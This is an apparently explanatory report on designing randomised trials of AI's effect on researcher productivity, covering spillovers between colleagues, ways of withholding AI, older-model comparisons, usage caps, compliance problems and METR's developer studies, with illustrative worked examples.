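Suppose half the lab has AI and colleagues' answers help only those without it, with $g_0 = 2$ and $g_1 = 0$. Researchers with AI produce 13 and those without it produce 11, so the gap is 2, while the total effect is 3. Suppose instead that a support team cancels its office hours because most people now ask agents. This hurts only the researchers without AI, so $g_0$ might be $-2$. They produce 9 and the gap grows to 4. The total effect is still 3, because when everyone has AI, the cancellation hurts no one.

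The bias also depends on the treated share, $p$. If a lab withholds AI from one researcher in twenty, $p$ is 0.95 and the bias depends almost entirely on $g_0$, the spillover on people without AI. If it gives AI to one in twenty, the bias depends mostly on $g_1$. A lab that already uses AI everywhere and is reluctant to take it from many people should therefore worry most about how much AI-produced work reaches the few people without it.

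Moving work between people can produce a gap in output even when AI adds nothing. Suppose Ines has AI and Paul doesn't, but each would finish ten equally long tasks a month either way. Their manager wrongly assumes that AI makes Ines faster and moves two of Paul's tasks to her. She works longer hours and completes twelve tasks, while Paul completes eight and has time to spare. Output per person shows a gap of four tasks in favour of AI, but the pair still completes 20 in total. If both had AI, the manager would have no reason to move tasks and each would finish ten, so the total effect is zero.

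In the rule's terms, the direct effect here is 4 and $g$ is $-4$. The individual figures are correct, and Ines does produce more than Paul, but adding up the lab's output would show that her extra tasks came from him. The total can also mislead if Paul spends his spare time on something valuable that the lab doesn't count. And a total for one lab in one month needs a comparison. We can interpret the figure of 20 only because the example also gives the output without AI.

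Opposite spillovers can cancel. If shared code adds 2 for every researcher in a fully treated lab and longer queues subtract 2, then $g = 0$ and the gap of 3 equals the total effect. Researchers without AI produce as much as they would if nobody in the lab had it, so their output doesn't reveal either spillover. If the lab then buys enough chips to clear the queues, the total effect rises from 3 to 5, but a repeat of the trial still gives 3. A lab that ran the trial every year to track acceleration would report no change that year, even though AI's contribution had grown by two thirds.

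Spillovers that cancel at one treated share may not cancel at another. A single agent can repair a data loader for the whole lab, so shared code may bring its full benefit when only a few people have AI, while queues get longer as more people join them. Suppose shared code adds 1 to output once a quarter of the lab is treated and never adds more, while queues subtract $2p$ at treated share $p$. With half the lab treated, the two cancel, and the trial finds an output of 13 with AI and 10 without. With everyone treated, output is 12, so the total effect is 2 instead of 3.

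### Deworming in Kenya: the comparison group benefits too

The best-known evidence that spillovers can hide most of a treatment's benefit comes from a trial of deworming drugs. Intestinal worms spread through soil and water contaminated by infected people, so curing one child also protects the children around them. In earlier trials, researchers had treated some pupils in a school and given others a placebo. Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, pointed out that such trials underestimate the benefit in two ways. They leave out the improvement in the placebo group, and they also subtract that improvement from the benefit to the treated. In one earlier trial in Jamaica, heavy whipworm infections fell by 95% among treated pupils and by 43% among those on placebo. Part of the drop in the placebo group may have had nothing to do with the drugs, because the trial had selected children with unusually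 heavy infections, which tend to become less extreme anyway.

Miguel and Kremer studied a project that treated whole schools. It covered 75 primary schools in western Kenya with more than 30,000 pupils. The project listed the schools alphabetically within each zone and assigned every third one to the same group, an approximation to a random draw. One group of 25 schools began treatment in 1998, another in 1999 and the last in 2001. In early 1999, before the second group had received any drugs, a survey measured how many pupils in the first two groups had moderate or heavy infections. These are the rates for boys of all ages and girls under 13:

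| | Pupils who took the drugs in their school's first year of treatment | Pupils who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Schools already treated | 24% | 34% |
| Schools not yet treated | 51% | 55% |

Comparing pupils who took the drugs with untreated pupils in the same schools gives a benefit of 10 percentage points. The benefit is 27 points when the comparison is with similar pupils in schools still waiting for the drugs. The estimates differ because untreated pupils in the treated schools were 21 points less likely to be infected than their counterparts in the waiting schools.

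The comparison between schools relies on how schools were assigned to treatment, but nobody randomised which pupils within a school took the drugs. Some were absent on the day, and some parents did not consent. The infection survey included only 77 untreated pupils from the treated schools. Miguel and Kremer argued that these pupils had been no healthier beforehand than their counterparts, and that any remaining bias probably made the spillover look too small. Even so, the separate estimates of the direct effect and the spillover are less reliable than the estimate of the overall effect on a school.

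Miguel and Kremer also found spillovers between schools, but the evidence for these was weaker after Alexander Aiken and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2015. The original code was meant to count all schools within six kilometres but counted only the twelve nearest. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (Hicks, Kremer and Miguel, 2015) compares the original and corrected estimates. The reduction in infections among untreated pupils in treated schools grew from 12 to 18 percentage points. The reduction for schools up to three kilometres away shrank slightly, from 11 to 9 points. For schools between three and six kilometres away, the reduction halved from 10 to 5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

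The effect on school attendance caused a longer dispute. Aiken and colleagues found no evidence of a total effect once they added the uncertain spillovers at three to six kilometres. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel replied in *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya* (2015) that the estimate for that distance was too noisy to be informative and that including it obscured a clear result. In *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme* (2015), Calum Davey and colleagues found strong evidence of better attendance when they combined both years, but not with every method of analysis. They judged the risk of bias to be high. Hicks and her co-authors, who had run the original study, attributed the weaker results to mistakes in how Davey's team weighted schools and dated the treatment.

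The effect on infections within schools held up through all this, and it matters most here. The two sides of the attendance dispute had the same data but disagreed about the total effect because they disagreed about how far away to count spillovers. A lab would have the same trouble with ideas and infrastructure, whose effects spread much further than the next desk and are hard to measure at a distance.

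### Job placement in France: the comparison group pays

A French experiment shows the opposite bias. The government paid private agencies to give intensive help to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Economists had long suspected that such programmes help some people find jobs at the expense of others. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested this in 235 local labour markets in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). They randomly assigned each market a share of eligible job seekers whom the agencies would offer help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly chose the individuals. The programme could hardly have affected job seekers in the markets with a share of zero, so they formed a comparison group that an ordinary trial lacks.

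Eight months later, among graduates who had no work at the start, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those without one in the same markets. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference, and the offer would have looked effective. But graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in markets where no one got help. Compared with graduates in those markets, the ones with an offer were only about 0.4 points more likely to have one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Within a year, their advantage over graduates without an offer in the same markets had also disappeared.

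Only about a third of those with an offer enrolled, so the effect on people who received help was larger. Crépon and colleagues calculated that for every 1,000 people helped, a comparison within the same markets would show a gain of 57 long-term jobs, while a comparison with untouched markets gives a gain of 36. There were also about 2,300 unhelped graduates for every 1,000 helped, and 48 of them missed out on a job because of the programme. The net loss of 12 jobs is well within the margin of error, and so is a small gain, but both are far below the within-market estimate of 57.

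The 2.1-point displacement is only weakly significant, and the experiment could not show that it grew with the share of graduates who got an offer. Crépon and colleagues explain that eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share with an offer from 25% to 75% changed the treated share of all competing job seekers by less than ten points. Similarly, if a lab's trial covers one team in a queue that the whole company uses, even a large change in that team's access may barely alter how long anybody waits.

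Displacement was much stronger where jobs were scarce. In areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, it reached 7.7 points, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty. In other areas, Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement. Their explanation is that employers can't expand freely when something else they need, such as management or equipment, is fixed in the short run, so more effective job seekers mostly take positions that others would have filled.

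Chips could matter in an AI lab in the way jobs did for counselling, since one researcher's extra experiments delay other people's only when chips are scarce. The analogy is imperfect because a lab can use AI to get more out of each chip, whereas counselling created no vacancies. Still, it suggests that the same trial could exaggerate AI's benefit in a month when chips are scarce and be roughly accurate when they are plentiful.

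### What a standard trial still estimates

A lab will rarely know who affects whom. Its trial can still be informative, as Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, proved. They began by defining an effect that makes sense when researchers affect one another. Let $a$ be the list of everyone's assignments except researcher $i$'s. With that list fixed, the effect of $i$'s own access is

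$$Y_i(1,a) - Y_i(0,a)$$

The expected average treatment effect, or EATE, is the average of this over all researchers, and then over all the random assignments that were possible in the trial. It is a direct effect, averaged over the mix of colleagues with and without AI that the trial creates. Without spillovers, it equals the ordinary average treatment effect.

Sävje and colleagues proved that the usual difference between group averages gets arbitrarily close to the EATE as the trial grows, provided that interference is limited. The result doesn't require knowing which researchers affect which others, or how. They call two people dependent if one affects the other or if some third person affects both. Let $d$ be the average number of people on whom someone is dependent, counting themselves, so that $d = 1$ with no spillovers. If a coin flip decides each person's access, the error shrinks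 at least as fast as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a trial with $n$ people, so interference is limited enough if $d$ becomes small relative to $n$ as the trial grows. Drawing a fixed number of treated people requires a slightly stronger condition.

Teams of ten whose members affect only one another would easily meet the condition, since $d$ stays at 10 however many teams join. A lab with shared infrastructure may not meet it, because if Ines maintains the scheduler and her access to AI changes everyone's output, every pair of researchers is dependent and $d = n$. Suppose a better scheduler helps people with AI more, because they have more experiments to run. A researcher's own access might then add 5 experiments if Ines has AI and 3 if she doesn't. If Ines has a 50% chance of getting AI, the EATE is about 4, but the estimate from any single trial will be near 5 or near 3, and adding participants won't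 bring it closer to 4.

If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the estimate isn't always wrong. Under the rule with $g$, each researcher affects all the others, but only by $g/n$. In a lab of 100 with $g = 2$ and exactly half treated, the EATE is 3.02 and the measured gap is 3. A lab should worry more about a few people or systems that have a large effect on everybody.

The way a lab randomizes can also bias the estimate. Ines and Paul, whose invented outputs appeared earlier, each gain 5 experiments from their own access and 2 from the other's. If the lottery always treats exactly one of them, the gap is 3, because only the withheld partner has a treated colleague. A separate coin flip for each would make treated and withheld researchers equally likely to have a treated colleague. Over many such pairs, treated researchers would average 16 experiments and withheld ones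 11, a gap of 5, which is the EATE. Sävje and colleagues therefore advise against pairing people who are likely to affect each other. Labs may be tempted to do so because two members of the same team make a well-matched pair.

Even when the estimate is close to the EATE, the usual margin of error may be too narrow. Standard formulas treat each researcher as a separate piece of evidence, but ten researchers whose results are correlated provide less evidence than ten whose results are independent. For trials that assign each researcher by an independent coin flip, Sävje and colleagues propose several corrections, one of which multiplies the estimated variance by a measure of how much interference there is. If everyone were dependent on exactly ten people, themselves included, the variance would grow tenfold and the margin of error would be about 3.2 times as wide. An estimate of 3 experiments,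 give or take 1, would become 3, give or take 3.2. This correction allows for the worst case. The true loss of precision may be smaller, but a lab can't tell without knowing more about who affects whom.

None of this recovers the total effect. The EATE is very close to 3 both in the lab where giving everyone AI adds 5 experiments per person and in the lab where it adds 1. Sävje and colleagues say that the EATE is not the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. They cite a proof by Guillaume Basse and Edoardo Airoldi that, under similarly weak assumptions, no method can reliably estimate that difference from such a trial, however large it is and even if the experimenter knows exactly who affects whom. A trial that withholds AI from one researcher in twenty estimates what AI adds for a person whose colleagues nearly all have it, and none of its possible random assignments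 resembles a lab without AI.

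## What can "withholding AI" mean when AI is built into the tools?

A lab that wants its researchers without AI to resemble researchers in a lab that has none can take away more than their chatbots. It can keep recent AI-written code out of their projects, stop AI agents from monitoring their training runs, or give them an old copy of the code and no network access. Each restriction blocks some spillovers, but the strictest ones also take away things people made without AI, which can leave these researchers worse off than they would be in a lab that had never had AI.

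### Six ways to withhold AI

Suppose nearly everyone in a lab has AI and finishes 15 experiments a month. Without any AI, everyone there would finish 10, so the total effect is 5. Paul has no AI, but his colleagues' AI helps him finish 2 more experiments a month. Half an experiment comes from each of four sources: new AI-written code, AI in shared services, colleagues' AI-assisted answers, and AI-written code that was already in the repository when the trial began. The trial is too short for new ideas to matter. The table below uses these invented numbers, and each row adds a restriction to the ones above it.

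| What Paul must do without | Paul finishes | Gap to treated colleagues | AI that still reaches him |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own chatbot and coding agent | 12 | 3 | Shared code, services, help, ideas |
| New AI-written code | 11.5 | 3.5 | Older AI-written code, services, help, ideas |
| AI in review, testing, search and monitoring | 11 | 4 | Older AI-written code, help, ideas |
| AI-assisted help from colleagues | 10.5 | 4.5 | Older AI-written code, ideas |
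| All code written since heavy AI use began | 9 | 6 | Ideas and results |
| The lab's network and his colleagues | 8 | 7 | What he already knows |

The gap more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row, although AI's contribution to the lab is the same in every row. In the last two rows the gap exceeds the total effect because withholding AI also removes things that don't depend on it. An old copy of the code lacks repairs that people made by hand (worth 1 experiment here), and a sealed room cuts Paul off from advice that colleagues would have given him even without AI (worth another 1). A real lab would see only one row and would not know whether its gap was above or below 5.

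**His own chatbot and coding agent.** This rule measures the direct effect of AI when a high share of researchers have it. It is the easiest rule to keep up for months, because the lab only changes one person's permissions. Many people outside the labs still work without these tools. In an Anthropic survey of quantitative social scientists, only 40% regularly used coding agents in October 2026. However, people who are used to AI may refuse to work without it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that a growing number of developers did.

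Even this rule needs a list of forbidden tools. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, and that people stop calling some tools "AI" once the tools become familiar. A lab has to decide whether Paul may keep code completion, and whether he may read the AI summary above his search results.

To keep new AI-written code away from Paul, the lab must be able to identify it, and labels help. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default adds a line to each change naming the model that helped write it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these lines to track models across public projects. But the label applies to the whole change, so it doesn't show which lines a person rewrote, and it is missing if someone pastes code from a chat window.

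Dependencies are a bigger obstacle. If Ines's agent changes the data loader and an engineer then writes a new feature by hand that relies on the change, Paul can't use the feature without also using the agent's work. To avoid that work, he would need his own branch of the code, which would drift further from everyone else's each week. Before AI, the whole staff wrote code he could use, but his branch would receive few updates because his colleagues now spend much of their time directing agents.

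**AI in review, testing, search and monitoring.** The lab can tag Paul's runs so that monitoring agents ignore them, and send his code to human reviewers. It can't easily give him a separate scheduler if an agent wrote the current one. Withholding the agents also leaves their work for someone else to do. If Ines reviews Paul's code by hand, she has less time for her own experiments, which slows down a treated researcher and narrows the gap between her and Paul. If nobody does the work, Paul has less support than researchers had before AI, when labs had people for it. Restoring those conditions for longer than a few weeks would probably mean hiring staff.

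**AI-assisted help from colleagues.** Ines can agree not to ask her agent Paul's questions, but she can't forget what it told her last week. The lab could allow Paul to consult only other researchers without AI, but that group may not include the person who knows the scheduler. Colleagues with no AI-derived knowledge were normal a few years ago, but they are now hard to find in a lab, and there is no practical way to confirm who they are.

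**Withholding all code written since heavy AI use began** would mean giving Paul a snapshot, or frozen copy, of the code from before then. This removes AI-written code without anyone having to identify it. But AI was already generating a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, so the snapshot would be more than two years old. It might not run on the lab's current chips or load its current models, and Paul would be studying outdated questions.

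The lab could give the treated researchers the same snapshot. Both groups would then start from the same code, and the difference in their output would show how much AI helps people working on that code. The result would leave out whatever AI had already contributed to the lab's newer code. The treated group would also be working in unusual conditions, because its agents might spend most of their time updating the old repository.

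**The lab's network and his colleagues.** In a sealed environment, Paul has a computer, a fixed set of files and perhaps his own allocation of chips. Nothing Ines does during the trial can reach or delay him. He still brings what he knows, including ideas and techniques from earlier AI-assisted research. Researchers have never done their ordinary work this way, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing so for long. But the arrangement is realistic enough to be useful for a task that takes hours or a few days.

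### Why removing AI doesn't bring back the old lab

Researchers who have AI withheld still work with code, staff and habits that AI has shaped, so their output doesn't show what the lab would have produced before AI. Someone at Anthropic who lost their agent would have to read, without help, a codebase that has been growing faster because of agents (METR cites an eightfold rise in merged code). Labs have also changed how they use their staff. For example, one OpenAI team cancelled its office hours.

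A model of researcher uplift from METR (2026) can be used to work out how much habits alone might matter. It divides a researcher's time between coding and everything else. Let $\beta$ be the share of time that went to coding before AI, $g$ the number of times faster that AI makes coding, and $\sigma$ a measure of how easily more of one kind of work can replace the other. Output then rises by a factor of

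$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

METR doesn't know the right value of $\sigma$ for AI research and tries a range. A value of $\sigma = 0.5$ means that extra code is a poor substitute for other work. With that value, $\beta = 0.5$ and $g = 4$, the formula gives $U = 16/9$, or about 1.78.

The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally both before and after they get AI. In this example, the optimal share of time for coding is half before AI and a third with it. If a trial withholds AI from Paul in the middle of a project, and his meetings, deadlines and plan still leave him only a third of his time for coding, his output falls to $8/9$ of its pre-AI level. The trial would compare this to his output with AI, which is $16/9$ of the pre-AI level, and report a speed-up of 2, although the speed-up over the pre-AI way of working is 1.78. The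 error would disappear if Paul had time to rearrange his work.

Rebuilding skills takes longer than rearranging a timetable. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. A researcher who learned a codebase mostly by delegating to an agent may therefore understand it less well without the agent than a colleague who always worked by hand. The trial tested how people learn new skills, so it is only indirect evidence about what experienced researchers lose over the years.

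Lost skills and unsuitable plans make researchers whose AI is withheld slower than their predecessors, while better infrastructure and repaired code make them faster. Nobody has measured the net effect, so a lab can't correct for it.

A short withholding experiment is better suited to estimating how much output a researcher would lose if they had to stop using AI next month. That estimate is useful to a lab that might have to shut a model down for security reasons. It is a poor guide to how far the lab would have got by now if AI tools had never arrived, because the lab would then have hired different people, written different code and chosen different projects.

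### Comparing with an older model

Instead of removing AI, a lab can give some researchers the newest model and others an older one. Fewer people are likely to refuse, and everyone can keep working roughly as they do now. The lab then learns what the newer model adds, but doesn't directly learn what AI as a whole adds.

METR's November pilot, by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, made this kind of comparison between people with Fable 5 and people with Opus 4.6, who worked on a script for fine-tuning (giving an existing model further training). Its 1.8-fold speed-up is based on how soon the people with Fable 5 matched what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours.

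The trial counted hours of active human work, so the figure measures the saving in those hours. The saving in calendar time could be larger or smaller, depending on how long participants left their agents running. The figure also applies only to one task and one level of performance. Later improvements to a script are often harder than early ones, so the ratio might have been different at the level reached after two hours. METR presents the work as a pilot of a method, in a series of notes that get less review than its main research.

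A chain of such comparisons can show how much AI speeds people up only if one of them includes a condition without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people $u$ times as fast as they would be without AI, and if speed-ups multiply, Fable 5 makes them $1.8u$ times as fast. That is 2.7 times if $u = 1.5$ and 5.4 times if $u = 3$, and the trial's results are consistent with both. Researchers would still have to measure $u$ by withholding AI altogether, on the same task and up to the same level of performance.

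On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to suspend it for all customers for 19 days. This accidentally created a comparison with an older model in ordinary work. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public projects, most of whom went back to Opus 4.8, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged within seven days. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the suspension, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

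This result need not contradict METR's, because the two studies measured different things. METR timed how quickly people reached a set standard. Hua counted whether changes got merged, and about 93% already did before Fable 5 was released. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, so a merge mainly shows that the author was satisfied. The developers did not slow down noticeably either. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 afterwards. But they had Fable 5 for only three days before they lost it, which is too short a time to reorganise their work around it.

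Hua also had to deal with a possible spillover, because the Fable 5 users might have slowed Opus 4.8 down for everyone when they moved to it. The comparison removes any slowdown that affects both groups equally. This helps in estimating what Fable 5 does for its user, but a lab interested in the total effect would want to count the slowdown.

A lab that uses an older model as its comparison has to freeze the model itself, because freezing only the surrounding software may make little difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks through a year-old release of Claude Code. The model completed 34, within one task of its results with the current release, and only the cost changed. A frontier lab can freeze its own models, whereas outside researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they need guarantees from AI companies that a model won't change during a study.

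Giving Paul an older model does not remove the spillovers in everyday work. He still downloads code written by Ines's newer model, and its extra experiments still compete with his for chips. The comparison is free of spillovers only if the work is also isolated.

### Limiting how much AI people use

A cap lets Paul use AI up to a daily limit while Ines uses as much as she likes. Whom the cap affects depends on where the lab sets the limit. The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day in August, so a $600 cap would have greatly restricted those using over $7,000 without affecting many of the lighter users.

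A trial that compares capped with unlimited AI use measures only the value of the use above the cap. That use is usually worth less per dollar than the use below the cap, because people with a limited budget keep AI for the jobs where it helps most. Suppose the first $100 a day saves Paul two hours and the next $500 saves him one. A trial that caps him at $100 would measure a saving of one hour from unlimited use, although AI saves him three hours in total. Testing several caps at once would give a curve of output against spending, but extending it to zero spending would be guesswork if the first few dollars provide most of the benefit.

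Researchers can also get around a cap. Someone who has used up their allowance can ask a colleague with money left to run a job, and the lab's records will then list the use under the colleague's name.

### What a sealed task gains and loses

METR's pilot combined an older-model comparison with a fixed task. A fixed task can prevent almost all spillovers if each participant starts from the same files and works alone, because participants can't hand the awkward parts to a colleague with a better model or switch to a task that suits them. A fixed task also makes progress directly comparable, because everyone is trying to improve the same number.

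A sealed task estimates the direct effect $D(0)$, which is what AI adds for a person unaffected by their colleagues' AI. In a working lab, AI could add more, because an agent may be much more useful on infrastructure that other agents have made easy to use, or when there is a long queue of AI-generated ideas to test. It could also add less if the extra experiments would just have to wait for chips.

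The task is another limitation, because shortening a script's running time has a clear score that an agent can check after every attempt. Much research has no such score, and the hard part may be deciding which script is worth speeding up. Even a perfect estimate for this task would therefore be a poor guide to a month in which Paul spends a week choosing a question, waits two days for a reviewer and abandons an experiment halfway through. Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners were well aware of the trade-off between long, realistic studies, which are prone to spillovers and contamination, and short, controlled ones, which may not reflect how people use AI.

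The blog post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheap study design in which no group has to work without AI. It suggests estimating how long a task would take a person without AI, then timing somebody doing it with the latest tools. One example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would have taken 80 hours of unassisted work in 2022. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model. Nobody has to give up AI, and there is no comparison group to contaminate. But the accuracy of the measured speed-up depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the interpreter would have taken 40 hours, the true speed-up is half the reported one, and people's estimates of how AI affects their own speed have been unreliable before.

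### Enforcing the rules

Any kind of withholding works only if people comply. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people experienced in running trials of AI assistance. The interviewees' studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and biology was the most common subject. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the advice comes mostly from people who had to recruit outsiders.

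The practitioners had made very different choices about the control condition. Some allowed a basic internet search, while others provided human experts or alternative software. They recommended stating exactly which tools or ways of working AI replaces, and agreeing on standard sets of permitted tools for common settings. One expected cheating to be a much greater problem than in a drug trial, where patients who aren't given the drug probably can't get it elsewhere.

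Their remedies included the following:

- monitoring the control group's use of AI and removing people who break the rules;
- an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty;
- restricted laptops and blocked websites;
- keeping the groups apart, through different schedules or recruitment from different places;
- incentives for following the rules.

Some of these measures would work better than others in a lab. A lab can log every request to its own models, but not what Paul types into his phone. Restricted laptops suit a written test, but Paul needs a terminal and access to a cluster, and an AI agent can run in both.

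Dropping rule-breakers from the analysis can bias the results more than the rule-breaking itself. Suppose the researchers who use AI despite being assigned to work without it are those with the hardest projects. If the lab drops them, the rest of their group has easier projects than the group with AI, and AI looks less useful than it is. An amnesty is more useful for counting violations than for deciding whom to drop. The lab can keep everyone in the analysis and use the count to judge how much the two groups differed in their use of AI.

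Paskov and colleagues observe that rewarding performance makes a study more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. A lab that bases promotions on output would have to exclude the months of the trial from those decisions. It could also pay people for the inconvenience of working without AI. METR's May survey asked respondents what they would hypothetically accept to give up their AI tools, and a lab could ask its own staff the same question before setting the payment.

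### When the comparison group may use AI too

Anthropic's trial with social scientists left the control group free to use AI. It recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave the treated group two months of free access to Claude Code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that the control group had 560 members and that about four fifths of each group answered the final survey. Anthropic found that 35% of the controls used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of the treated group. For robustness checks, which test whether a result survives reasonable changes to the method, the figures were 39% and 28%. Faisal also reports that 14% of the controls later paid for the subscription that includes Claude Code, as did 31% of the treated group, so the continuing difference between the groups was only partly due to the trial's design.

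A gap of 7 percentage points in use leaves very little of AI's effect visible. Suppose using AI for analysis saves a researcher 10 hours a month, and the offer of free access matters only because it leads some people to use AI. The treated group saves an average of $0.42 \times 10 = 4.2$ hours and the control group $0.35 \times 10 = 3.5$. The trial finds a difference of 0.7 hours, 7% of the true saving. In general, if $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the shares of the treated and control groups that use AI,

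$$\text{measured difference} = (u_1 - u_0) \times \text{effect of using AI}$$

The usual correction for non-compliance divides the measured difference by $u_1 - u_0$. Here, $0.7/0.07$ gives back the 10 hours. In Hua's results, Fable 5 users named the model in 82.3% of their pull requests before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 26.9% after it. Average use with access, before and after the suspension, was therefore about 54 points higher than use without it. Dividing the 1.4-point difference in merge rate by 0.54 gives about 2.6 points, close to Hua's own estimate of 2.7 points for a pull request that used Fable 5.

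Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance errors. Faisal estimates that free access increased papers submitted or posted by 3.5%, with an interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. Divided by 0.07, this becomes an increase of 50%, with an interval from −91% to +207%. A trial with a 7-point gap in AI use would need about 200 times as many participants to be as precise as one in which all of the treated group and none of the controls used AI, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap ($1/0.07^2 \approx 204$).

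The correction can also be wrong. Dividing the trial's 14% rise in projects started by 0.07 gives 200%, which would mean that using AI for analysis triples the number of projects a person starts. More likely, free access also helped in other ways. It raised the use of AI for data cleaning and robustness checks, and it may have given people who already used AI a better tool. The division is valid only if the assignment affects output solely through the kind of use the lab counts.

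Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist set out the reasoning behind the correction in 1994. Some people would use AI whichever group they were in, and others would use it in neither. Random assignment puts the same share of each kind in both groups, so their results cancel out when the lab subtracts one group's average from the other's. Assuming nobody avoids AI because the lab offered it, the remaining difference comes from people who use AI only if the lab offers it. Dividing that difference by their share of the participants gives the average effect on them.

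Spillovers break this reasoning because a person who never uses AI can still produce more in one group than in the other. In pairs like Ines and Paul, a researcher finishes 10 experiments without AI, plus 5 if they use it and 2 if their colleague uses it. The lottery treats exactly one member of each pair. If 90% of treated researchers use AI, and 20% of withheld researchers use it against the rules, a researcher who never uses AI would average 10.4 experiments in the treated group, where their colleague is withheld, and 11.8 in the withheld group, where their colleague is treated, so the people who never use AI no longer cancel out when the two groups are compared.

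Across all pairs, treated researchers average $10 + 0.9 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 14.9$ experiments and withheld researchers average $10 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 2 = 12.8$. Dividing the gap of 2.1 by the 0.7 difference in use gives 3, but the direct effect is 5 and the total effect is 7. Separate coin flips for the two colleagues would raise the corrected figure to the direct effect, but not to the total effect. With the paired lottery, the lab would also have found 3 if everybody had obeyed the rules, so the correction accounts for the contamination but not the spillover.

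## What goes wrong when single tasks or individual researchers are randomised?

The smallest units a lab can randomise are single tasks and individual researchers. If it randomises tasks, every researcher works both with and without AI, and what happens on one task can change how long the next one takes. If it randomises researchers for the whole trial, each person stays in one condition, but colleagues who share code and advice end up in different conditions.

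### The appeal of randomising tasks

Researchers differ a great deal in speed. If Ines has AI for a month and Paul doesn't, she may get more done only because she is faster. Randomising each task separately avoids this problem, because Ines's tasks with AI are compared with her own tasks without it.

The gain in precision can be large. Suppose $N$ researchers each do $m$ tasks, half of the trial is treated, and AI has the same effect on everyone. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between researchers in their typical speed, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance among one researcher's tasks. If there is no interference, the variance of the estimated effect is

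$$\text{assigning people:}\quad \frac{4}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{assigning tasks:}\quad \frac{4\,\sigma_w^2}{Nm}$$

Randomising researchers instead of tasks multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by $1 + m\,\sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2$, where $m$ is the number of tasks per researcher, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between researchers, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between tasks done by the same researcher. With 16 tasks each and equal variances, the factor is 17, so a trial that randomised researchers would need 272 of them to be as precise as one that randomised the tasks of 16 researchers. A lab can reduce the difference by adjusting for what each researcher produced before the trial, but few labs have researchers to spare.

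### METR's two trials

METR's trial of early 2025 used this design with 16 experienced open-source developers. Becker and colleagues asked them to list real bug fixes and features they wanted to work on, in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for that task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

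The analysis fitted this equation:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. The forecast accounts for differences in task difficulty, and it was made before the coin flip, so the flip can't have influenced it. The percentage change in time is $e^{\beta}-1$, estimated at +19%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

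That result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor called Cursor. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and covered 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
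| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it based this partly on conversations with them and called its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It worried most about the developers who refused to take part and the tasks that others held back, and the lower pay probably made both problems worse. One developer said he avoided entering tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the speedup.

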